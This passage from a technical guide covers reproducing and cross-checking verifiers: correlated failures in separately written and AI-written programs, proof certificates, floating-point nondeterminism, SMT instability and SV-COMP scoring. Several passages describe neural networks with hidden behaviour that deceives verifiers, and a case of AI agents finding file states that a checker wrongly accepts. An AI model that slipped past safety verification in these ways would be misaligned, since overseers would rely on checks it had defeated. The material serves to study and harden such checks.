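The gap between claimed and confirmed success comes from five pilot cases that Chen could test against repaired versions. Four of them counted as successes on the benchmark (80%), and Chen strictly confirmed one (20%). The sample is very small, and Chen chose the cases because they were feasible to test, not at random. For the whole pilot, Chen gives only a range of 5% to 25% for the confirmation rate.

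The scripts' own success messages were unreliable. Of the 17 messages that Chen could check against a repaired program, 11 still appeared after the flaw was gone. The scripts also gave no success message in 4 of the 10 cases where the signal disappeared after the repair. Chen reports this as a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45%, which is hardly better than giving a success message at random in 60% of cases. But these figures count any signal that disappears after a repair as genuine, and five of those ten signals had failed G2, so the true error rates could be somewhat different.

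The study has a single author, its results are labeled exploratory, and its case-level figures come from one benchmark, so the figures can't establish how often such systems fail in general. But they show why rerunning the scripts isn't enough, since another team would mostly have received the same misleading messages.

Raters can also use both control tests to check an assurance tool. If the verifier classifies a detector as unsafe, raters can run the verifier on a copy in which engineers have fixed the flaw. If the result is still "unsafe", the original verdict may not have been based on that flaw.

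### Running a reproduction

Both teams should agree on the terms before the work starts. The developers first freeze a release and identify it by its commit hash, a fingerprint of the exact code, because the code in a live repository may change. The artefact guidelines that security conferences publish as secartifacts require a stable reference of this kind. The conferences collect another at the end of the review, because authors may change the artefact in response to reviewers.

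The developers then deposit the program, inputs and expected outputs in a permanent archive. Two of the artefacts in Chen's survey were online at the first check but had expired by the time Chen tried to download them. It is best for the outside team to record its own outputs before opening the expected ones, since people tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get the number they expected.

The teams need to write down their tolerances beforehand, as with the thresholds in an evidence gate. For the verifier, they might require identical verdicts on every scene but allow running times to differ by up to 20%. Results that involve rounding may need a separate allowance for numerical differences between machines.

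Private help is harder to control. If a developer emails the outside team a missing setting, the run shows only that the tool works with its developer's help. The teams should either ban such messages or log them all, along with every change they make. Chen reported runs of unmodified artefacts separately from runs after repairs to the environment, which is a good model. Those repairs took between 7 and 132 seconds, so needing one is not a serious failing. But the developers should include the repair in the next release, and someone else should then repeat the run using only the written instructions.

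Outside teams should publish failed reproductions as well as successful ones. If five teams try and only the one that succeeds reports its result, readers will see a perfect record. A failure report should distinguish a tool that would not install from one that ran and gave the wrong verdict, because only a wrong verdict contradicts the developers' result.

### Correlated errors in separately written programs

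The chance that two separately written programs both fail on the same input equals the product of their error rates only if their failures are independent. If two verifiers each miss 1% of unsafe scenes and fail independently, both will miss only 1 in 10,000 of those scenes. N-version programming, in which engineers run several separately written versions of a program and accept the majority's answer, relies on similar reasoning.

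In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each also had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

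They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

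Shared teaching does not explain the result, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

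Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the student programmers' development process was too casual, the 200-case test too weak and the program too small. They also pointed to their own later experiment, which had found very few identical faults.

Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics' 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected independence.

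The reply is convincing on independence, but the objection about size is still partly valid. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other applications.

Using more than one version still reduced failures in the experiment. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three, roughly 17 times lower. If failures had been independent, the published counts imply that the majority vote's rate would have been only about 0.000001. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore useful evidence, but a rater shouldn't multiply their error rates.

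### How independence is lost

Two teams can share a mistake without communicating. If their verifiers call the same solver library, a bug in it affects both. Teams may not know that they share code. Chen found that one anonymous repository was a copy of another project's benchmark. Shared data causes a similar problem, since two correct programs will both give a wrong score on mislabelled scenes.

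Funding affects an assessor's judgement more than it affects the code. An assessor who hopes for another contract from the developer may stop testing early or describe a failure as a minor issue. A paid assessment can still be correct, but the report should identify who paid and whether they could block publication.

AI makes a second implementation much cheaper, but it also adds a new way for both implementations to share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification asked for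 the smallest circle containing them. Some programs written in different languages by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures here, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

Using the same model for both jobs is worse. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when one model had written all three. Changing the prompt made little difference. Many of the models were small or already old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

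If the developers used AI to write a verifier, the outside team should use a different company's model, or none, to write its own version. It should work from the specification without seeing the developers' code. It also needs test cases whose correct answers come from a source other than the two programs, because programs that share a mistake will give the same wrong answer.

### When a proof checker can replace a rerun

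Rerunning a verifier repeats its bugs, and writing a second one takes a lot of work. Another option, tried with the model checker Kind 2, is to have the tool produce a proof certificate that a separate program checks.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example. Suppose a solver reports that no true-or-false values of x and y satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. x or y
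2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs only two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, y would have to be true under condition 1 and false under condition 2. Second, if x is true, y must be true under condition 3 and false under condition 4, so no values satisfy the conditions. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be a short program.

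Engineers rarely need a certificate when the pedestrian verifier returns a verdict of unsafe, because they can run the detector on the scene in question and see whether it fails. They have no similar test for a verdict of safe.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) states that, to be relied on, a checker should be significantly simpler than the verifier and give strong guarantees. For the check to be independent, the two programs must also share no code. Marabou, a neural network verifier, did not meet that requirement when *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) described it, because its checker was part of Marabou. That checker also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

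If a suitable checker accepts a certificate for every safe verdict, readers can trust those verdicts without rerunning the verifier. Checking claims about the verifier's speed or its share of undecided cases still requires a rerun.

Philipp found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers that could lead them to accept false results. Philipp's system therefore has two checkers for most certificate formats, each with its own proof of correctness. The two are not fully independent, because the AI agents that wrote the second checker could read the definitions behind the first. Errors can also remain in simple code that the proofs don't cover. Before Philipp extended the proofs to the code that reports the verdict, a deliberately altered checker passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

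The checker's input is another weak point. One solver that Philipp tested produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. A faulty converter in the pedestrian verifier would have the same effect. *SoK* (2026) adds that users must trust the theorem statement itself.

The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, consists of 175,187 files for the Lean proof checker. A critic argued that the proof was empty because one of its intermediate conditions was always true. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) rebuilt the archive in about 52 hours and confirmed that the condition was trivial. But the final theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A trivial step does not invalidate a proof if a sound checker accepts the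 whole proof.

Schiller's rebuild relied on the official Lean program and on a ready-made copy of its mathematics library, so it would have repeated any bug in either. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out that a separately written checker can catch mistakes in Lean's own checking code. Schiller notes that other groups have reported running such checkers on this proof.

### The PROOF Ladder

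*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, November 2026) proposed the PROOF scale for research in which AI agents write the code. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| PROOF level | What the researchers must have |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, and tests that cover most of the code, ideally at least 95% |
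| 2. Published | Public data and a statement of how they used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions for regenerating the results, ideally byte for byte, and confirmation that they have done so themselves |
| 4. Traceable | All raw data, a full history of changes, the prompts to the AI and a log of work done without it |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with at least one different AI agent, with results inside ranges published at level 2 |
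| 6. Attested | Public, verifiable statements by trusted outsiders that they have regenerated the results with several agents |

PROOF levels are not TRLs and are easy to overrate. A project can reach PROOF level 5 without outside involvement, because the same researcher may direct both AI agents. Such a project would not meet TRL 5's requirement for outside reproduction. Only PROOF level 6 requires outsiders, whose statements might be cryptographically linked to their public research identities so that readers can confirm who made them.

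Barnes cautions that even level 6 does not mean the results are correct, because the original observations may be corrupt or several AI agents may have introduced the same bug. The experiments with coding agents suggest that identical bugs are a realistic worry. Barnes also acknowledges that the levels are somewhat arbitrary. The software accompanying the proposal supports projects only up to level 3.

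Few assurance tools will be worth the effort of level 6. But it takes very little work to publish the acceptable ranges in advance and to ask the outside team for a signed statement naming the release it tested and the AI models it used.

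## Getting the same result on different machines

Level 5 on the ladder also requires a tool to give matching results on every platform in its claim scope. A rerun by an outside team can't establish this if the team uses the same kind of computer as the developers. The raters have to decide how closely the results must match before anyone tests them.

### Four standards of agreement

| Standard | Example for the pedestrian verifier | Claims that need it |
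|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Output files from two machines have the same digital fingerprint | Audits that compare fingerprints; exact replay of an incident |
| Values within a tolerance | Safety margins of 0.412 and 0.413, with 0.01 allowed | Reported scores, margins and error rates |
| Identical verdicts | Both machines return "undecided" | Release rules, and any claim about the share of undecided cases |
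| No contradiction | One machine returns "safe" and a slower one "undecided" | Claims that a verdict of safe or unsafe can be relied on |

Two machines can produce values that agree within a tolerance and still give different verdicts. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, margins of 0.001 and −0.001 agree, but the first means safe and the second means unsafe.

A change from "safe" to "undecided" is tolerable because it takes up the engineers' time without misleading them. If one machine returns "safe" and another "unsafe" for the same question, at least one verdict is wrong. But the detector itself may behave differently on two machines, so the question has to name the machine that will run it. Raters should also compare the verdicts from all the machines at once. If three machines return "safe", "undecided" and "unsafe" in that order, comparing each with the next would miss the contradiction.

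Few assurance tools need results that match bit for bit, but some proposals for checking international AI agreements do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses rerunning parts of a declared AI workload to check the declaration. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which inspectors receive only hashes (digital fingerprints) of a data centre's traffic. The operator must later produce matching data, either from storage or by running the work again. Changing one bit changes the whole hash, so the check can't allow for small numerical differences. Inspectors also can't tell from a mismatch whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a software error.

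A rater can sensibly require most verifiers to give identical verdicts on different machines. If a verifier has a time limit, the rater could instead require only that its verdicts not contradict each other, and separately limit how many may become undecided.

### Why machines disagree

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. Subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

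Neural networks add up very long lists of numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each list among its cores and then combines the partial sums, and the split depends on which small program, or kernel, it runs. Software libraries choose kernels for speed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran an automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The search chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine calculations. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the settings for one of the nine. The GPUs' matrix units also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations, and compilers can rearrange or merge operations.

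Batch size can also change the result. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change which kernel it uses or how the kernel splits a sum. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason hosted language models give varying answers even at settings that should remove randomness. The kernels that language models normally use to produce answers don't depend on the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, which many engineers had blamed for the variation.

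Results can also differ for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. A different random seed can change the path a search takes, and a time limit gives a slow machine fewer steps. Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's software inserted the current date into every prompt. When a set of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone.

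### A verdict that flips

Suppose computers store only three significant digits. The pedestrian detector reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds 102. For one scene, the verifier adds 100, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 to find the lowest score that a permitted change in lighting could produce. The true total is 101.8, so the detector could miss the pedestrian and the scene is unsafe.

| Step | Machine A adds the large number first | Machine B adds the small numbers first |
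|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 0.6 = 100.6, rounded to 101 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| 2 | 101 + 0.6 = 101.6, rounded to 102 | 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 |
| 3 | 102 + 0.6 = 102.6, rounded to 103 | 100 + 1.8 = 101.8, rounded to 102 |
| Verdict | Safe, because 103 exceeds 102 | Unsafe, because 102 does not exceed 102 |

Machine A misses the violation because its rounding error of 1.2 is larger than the 0.2 by which the score falls short. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so rounding in a few additions of numbers this size could change the verdict only if the margin were around 0.00000000000001. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three digits.

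### Differences in image models

*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) compared the outputs of 19 image models on a CPU with those from a GPU and from compiled versions of the models. It made 168 comparisons at each of four tolerances, from 0.000001 to 0.001. Of the 672 comparisons, 484 (72%) passed.

Tiny numerical differences probably did not cause most of the failures, although Li concludes that they did. At each of the three tightest tolerances, 120 comparisons passed, and 124 passed at the loosest. If rounding had been the main cause, a tolerance a thousand times looser should have let far more than four additional comparisons pass. Li's own breakdown of the failures points mainly to operations that one platform only partly supported and to steps that depend on the order of a list.

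One of Li's object detectors had the second problem. Differences below 0.00001 changed the order of its candidate boxes, and the step that removes overlapping boxes then kept different ones. Sorting the boxes by score and then by position restored agreement with almost no loss of speed. A team testing a pedestrian detector should look for such a cause before loosening the tolerance, because a different box could change whether the detector reports someone in the road.

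### Repeatable language models

An AI-based assurance tool may depend on a language model, which chooses its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model that always picked the most likely next token, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

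Such differences can change test scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the combinations was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger set of problems, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was only about 1 point, so scores on small test sets call for particular caution.

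Extra precision makes differences rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues compared three models on four sets of problems across three types of GPU. In bfloat16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each set produced different text on at least two GPU types. 32-bit arithmetic reduced this to at most 0.51%. When they also fixed the order of addition in the largest part of the calculation, only one problem still differed, in one of the twelve combinations of model and problem set. They traced it to a part of the model where they had not fixed the order. They estimate that reducing numerical noise tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens only about tenfold, so only exact agreement is completely safe.

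A "deterministic" setting still needs testing with the specific model being used. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They varied the batch size, the way the software divided up a prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. With a Llama model, the results from vLLM's mode were identical bit for bit in all 784 comparisons. With a Gemma model, every deterministic configuration they tried failed some comparisons in every type of test. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved much of its design correct. But they define determinism for a fixed platform, so this result is not evidence that two types of GPU would give the same results.

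### Verifiers made wrong by rounding

Rounding can cause a neural network verifier to give wrong results in two ways. The verifier may neglect rounding errors in its own calculations, or it may analyse an ideal network that computes exactly, although the real network rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting these errors led to missed violations. They found inputs that contradicted one verifier's safe verdicts, and they constructed networks for which another verifier gave wrong verdicts.

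Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. They built digit-recognition networks with hidden behaviour that depended on numerical precision or the order of addition. One network classified about 98% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and almost none in 32-bit. All ten configurations missed the hidden behaviour in the precision test and in the hardest ordering test.

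Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive, so the results do not show how often ordinary networks cause missed violations. The hidden behaviour in the hardest ordering test did not appear in any of the eight environments where they ran the network. But they proved that the usual methods of bounding a network's output give no general guarantee when the order of addition is unknown. One such method, interval arithmetic, gives a guarantee if it follows the deployed network's exact precision, rounding and order. This is a good reason for a verifier's claim scope to name the platform the network will run on.

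A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still give wrong verdicts if the network it checks rounds its calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a verifier that used exact fractions and had a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that the network also calculated exactly. For normally trained networks, Murray's search found no wrong verdicts on ordinary test images at the usual size of disturbance. With deliberately altered weights, it found at least 24 missed violations among 9,549 digit images that the verifier had judged safe. On a network for colour photographs, it found 370, or 7.9% of the images judged safe. The altered digit network was still 98.33% accurate, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. A company that verifies its own detectors has less reason to worry about this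 than one that receives them from suppliers.

Murray's remedy is a new verifier that calculates how large the network's rounding errors could be and returns "safe" only if the margin exceeds them. It rejected every known false verdict. The share of digit images it judged safe fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%, but the share of colour photographs fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Additional measurements in higher precision raised the share for photographs to 32.95%. Murray proved the method correct, but the program that implements it has not been proved correct.

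A software library can also change how many wrong verdicts a verifier gives. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general program verifiers on 912 cases, with and without code that describes the mathematical functions the networks call. With code from the MUSL library, the verifier CBMC raised 25 false alarms instead of 121, but another verifier, PeSCo, missed 27 violations instead of 10. A team therefore can't assume that a library change that helps one tool will help another.

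### Solvers and irrelevant edits

Many verifiers pass their hardest questions to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The order and names of the conditions don't change the correct answer, but they can affect how the solver searches for it. According to *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small solver for checking programs, renaming a variable can make a developer's proof fail.

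Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured this effect on 60,000 shuffled versions of queries from program checkers and a solver competition. They ran two leading solvers, cvc5 and Z3, with a twenty-minute limit, and counted a query as unstable if its running times varied at least as much as their average, or if a solver finished some versions and ran out of time on others. Up to 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among hard queries, the highest figure was 29%, for Z3 on queries from one type of program checker. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes in their original order and almost no time in another.

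Evans and colleagues measured running times, not contradictory answers. This kind of instability changes a verdict from "safe" to "undecided", which breaks the standard that verdicts be identical but not the standard that they never contradict each other. Their figures also depend on the time limit, because a query that always finishes within twenty minutes might often fail to finish within five.

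One remedy is to rewrite equivalent queries into a standard form before solving them. Finding a perfect standard form is very hard, so *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) uses an approximate version of this method and reports a significant improvement. A new version of the solver can still change the result, because the method addresses only changes to the input.

### Remedies and their costs

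| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition | Different totals from the same numbers | Slower runs | Parts of the system without a fixed order; errors that every machine repeats |
| Outward rounding | Missed violations due to the verifier's own rounding | More undecided verdicts | Rounding in the network itself |
| Exact arithmetic | All rounding in the verifier | Often very slow | Rounding in the network itself |
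| Pinned environment | Unplanned changes to libraries, compilers and drivers | Old bugs and security flaws remain | Differences between processors |
| Reproducible build | Different programs from the same source code | Work to remove dates, file paths and similar traces | Different behaviour of the same program on different hardware |
| Checkable certificate | Reliance on a wrong verdict of safe | Time and storage for each certificate | Undecided verdicts; a certificate for the wrong question |

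With outward rounding, the verifier calculates a range by rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In the three-digit example, machine A would get a range from 100 to 103, which extends above and below 102, so its verdict would be undecided. Machine B would get a range from 101 to 102, which does not exceed 102, so its verdict would still be unsafe. The verdicts would still differ, but neither machine would miss the violation.

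Exact arithmetic gives the same total whatever order the numbers are added in, but the numerators and denominators of the fractions can become enormous. One preparatory calculation for Murray's colour-photograph network took tens of hours with exact fractions. Murray replaced most of it with ordinary arithmetic plus a strict account of the rounding error, which took 19.5 seconds and gave almost the same answer.

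How much a fixed order slows a language model depends on how engineers achieve it. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, which is about 62% longer and a 38% loss in throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) incorrectly describes this as a throughput loss of about 61.5%. Later systems try to reduce the slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard kernels and fixes the batch size, while *LLM-42* (2026) applies extra checks only to requests that need repeatable answers. The selective approach would suit a company that needs to replay its safety verdicts but not its staff's everyday questions.

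Reproducible builds let outsiders confirm that a program came from the published source code. Two people who compile the same source with the same tools should get files that match byte for byte. This check is useful before a cross-platform test because it confirms that both teams are running the same program.

Certificates avoid much of the problem, because two machines can produce different certificates for the same scene and a proof checker can accept both.

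### A test matrix

A test matrix lists the combinations of settings on which a team will run the same cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) covers three NVIDIA GPUs, a Huawei processor and batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. For the pedestrian verifier, the team might vary the processor, the number of scenes in a batch, the order of the conditions sent to the solver, and the version of the numerical library. With three options for each of the first three settings and two library versions, there are 54 combinations. The nine runs below pair every option for each setting with every option for the others at least once.

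| Run | Processor | Scenes per batch | Order of conditions | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CPU | 1 | Original | Current |
| 2 | CPU | 8 | Shuffle 1 | Next |
| 3 | CPU | 32 | Shuffle 2 | Current |
| 4 | GPU type 1 | 1 | Shuffle 1 | Current |
| 5 | GPU type 1 | 8 | Shuffle 2 | Current |
| 6 | GPU type 1 | 32 | Original | Next |
| 7 | GPU type 2 | 1 | Shuffle 2 | Next |
| 8 | GPU type 2 | 8 | Original | Current |
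| 9 | GPU type 2 | 32 | Shuffle 1 | Current |

Changing one setting at a time would take eight runs but could miss faults that appear only when two particular settings are combined. Tests by Qin and colleagues revealed a fault of this kind. When SGLang's deterministic mode ran the Llama model with one attention library, it passed every comparison. With another library, it passed every test of batch size but only 3 of 384 comparisons between two ways of processing the same text. Nine runs can still miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings are combined, so a team with enough computing time should run all 54 combinations on a smaller set of scenes.

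Before comparing the other runs, the team should repeat run 1 without changing anything. If the result differs, the tool isn't repeatable on one machine, and the team can't confidently attribute other differences to the platform.

The scenes should include a random sample and a separate group with margins close to zero, where verdicts are most likely to flip. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how often users will see a disagreement. A reasonable rule is that the software fails the gate if any scene gets both a safe and an unsafe verdict, while changes between safe and undecided count towards a limit that the team sets beforehand. Many of those changes may come from slower processors reaching the time limit. Some solvers can limit the number of steps instead of the time, which removes this cause but makes the waiting time less predictable.

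If the failures all involve one processor, the developers can remove it from the claim scope and keep level 5 for the others.

### Consistent errors and hidden variation

Nine matching runs are no evidence that the verdicts are correct. The exact verifier that Murray examined would miss the same violations on every machine. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism while always producing the wrong output. At least some scenes in the matrix therefore need known answers from a source other than the tool.

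Forcing determinism can also hide variation that matters. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a model that appears safe when it always picks the likeliest token can still produce dangerous answers when its choices are slightly random. Suppose that under its normal, partly random settings, a model gives a forbidden answer to a particular request once in 100 attempts on average. If testers remove the randomness, they may never see that answer, however often they repeat the request. With the normal settings, a few hundred independent attempts would probably produce it. Testers should therefore use the settings that users will have. Where computing time allows, Yuan and colleagues recommend several random runs, reported with error bars. For a single run without randomness, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic.

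The same problem affects solvers. A developer who finds a random seed that makes a proof succeed can fix that seed, and the proof will keep succeeding, but a change as small as renaming a variable can make it fail. It is better to try many seeds and orderings first, record how often the proof fails, and fix the seed only for the release whose results other people will need to reproduce.

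## External test collections

To reach level 5, a tool must also succeed on an external corpus, a collection of test cases that its developers did not write, select or use for tuning. This is required because a verifier that gives the same verdicts for every outside team and on every machine can still fail on kinds of cases its developers overlooked.

### What makes a corpus external

| Question | Good answer for the pedestrian verifier | Warning sign |
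|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | A testing firm filmed the scenes and built the detectors | The developers generated the scenes with their own software |
| Who selected them? | The firm drew them at random from a stated set | The developers left out scenes on which the verifier ran out of time |
| Have the developers seen them or tuned on them? | Nobody on the team had access before the run | The team had tried earlier versions on the same scenes |
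| How does anyone know the right answers? | A repeatable failure for each unsafe scene and a checked proof for each safe one | The answers are the majority verdict of similar tools |
| Do the cases resemble the claimed use? | Detectors of realistic size, on ordinary roads | Small networks that read handwritten digits |

Whether a corpus is external depends on who wrote it, who selected the cases, and whether the developers tuned their software on it. Selection is the easiest to overlook. If the developers pick 300 scenes from a public collection of 10,000, they can get a clean result by leaving out the scenes their software handles badly, even though they wrote none of the collection.

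An external corpus can still be a poor test. If some of its reference answers are wrong, correct verdicts on those cases will count as errors. A good result also provides little evidence about the claimed use if the cases are unlike it.

### Why a self-written suite supports only level 4

Developers who overlook a kind of case when they write a tool will probably overlook it again when they write the tests. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, measured how large this effect can be. For each of 30 file-management tasks, they had language models write a program to check whether an AI agent had left the files in the right state, along with test cases for that program. The models never saw the checking scripts that human experts had already written for the same tasks.

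The checking programs agreed with the experts' scripts on all 141 self-written cases, 62 of which were deliberate near misses. They agreed on 113 of 122 file states that AI agents later produced while attempting the tasks. The nine disagreements were six false alarms and three missed violations.

The self-written suite contained 107 failed states, so the zero-failure formula would have put the missed-violation rate below about 2.8%. On the agents' work, the programs missed 3 of 75 violations, or 4%. These samples are too small to show that the true rates differ. But the three misses came from requirements that the programs did not check and the suite did not test, so rerunning the suite would never have revealed them. The agents were also searching for file states that the programs would accept, which is a good way to find gaps in a checker.

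Li and colleagues then revised the three faulty programs and removed all three misses, though the revised programs would need testing on new cases.

A test suite written by a tool's own team can show that the tool's parts run together and do what the team intended. That is enough for level 4 but not for level 5, since the team may have overlooked problems that its tests don't cover.

### SV-COMP

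The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares tools that check ordinary programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which covered 74 verifiers. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The 2026 edition had 1,731 Java tasks and 36,402 C tasks, and the C tasks covered six properties, such as memory safety and whether the program always ends. Some of the programs come from real software, including Linux device drivers. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each task.

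| Verdict | Program is safe | Program is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +2 | −32 (missed violation) |
| Unsafe | −16 (false alarm) | +1 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |

One missed violation cancels the points from sixteen correct "safe" verdicts, so guessing "safe" gains points on average only if the guess is right more than 94% of the time (32/34). That discourages careless guessing, but it is far too lenient as a safety threshold, because a tool whose "safe" verdicts were wrong one time in twenty would still gain points from them.

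For many tasks, a correct verdict earns points only if the verifier also supplies a witness, a file that separate programs called validators use to try to confirm the verdict. A witness for "unsafe" describes how the program goes wrong, and a witness for "safe" gives facts that help to rebuild the proof. For some kinds of program, such as those that use arrays or floating-point numbers, a "safe" verdict doesn't need a witness because the formats or the validators can't yet handle such programs. In those cases, the organisers only compare the verdict with the expected answer.

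The table shows some of the medal winners.

| Category and place | Verifier | Tasks solved | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C tasks, 1st | UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| All C tasks, 2nd | CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
| All C tasks, 3rd | Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |
| Concurrent C programs, 3rd | iekke | 2,473 | 216 | 44 | 22 |
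| Java, 1st | JBMC | 1,033 | 315 | 1 | 13 |
| Java, 3rd | JLiSA | 617 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is a poor guide for choosing an assurance tool. CPAchecker solved about 5,000 more C tasks than the winner and missed no violations, but came second because the scoring gives each category similar weight, regardless of how many tasks it contains. JBMC won the Java category despite missing 13 violations. A team that needs to trust every "safe" verdict might prefer JLiSA, which solved far fewer tasks but made no mistakes.

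The best tools have very low error rates. UAutomizer gave a verdict on 5,436 unsafe C programs and was wrong about three, or 0.06%. Its main weakness is that it left slightly more than half of all the C tasks unsolved.

The SV-COMP tasks are not an external corpus for a verifier that took part, because its developers had many chances to tune it on those tasks. The tasks are public, and during a training phase before the final evaluation, teams submit new versions, see the results and fix bugs. The organisers freeze the tasks only about two weeks before this phase ends. In 2026 they carried out 7.5 million verification runs during training, compared with about 1.1 million in the final evaluation.

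A rater can still get external evidence from the collection by running an old release on newer tasks. The number of C tasks rose from 33,353 in 2025 to 36,402 in 2026, and developers could not have tuned an early 2025 release on tasks that did not yet exist. Since anyone may contribute tasks, the rater should leave out tasks from the tool's own developers.

### VNN-COMP

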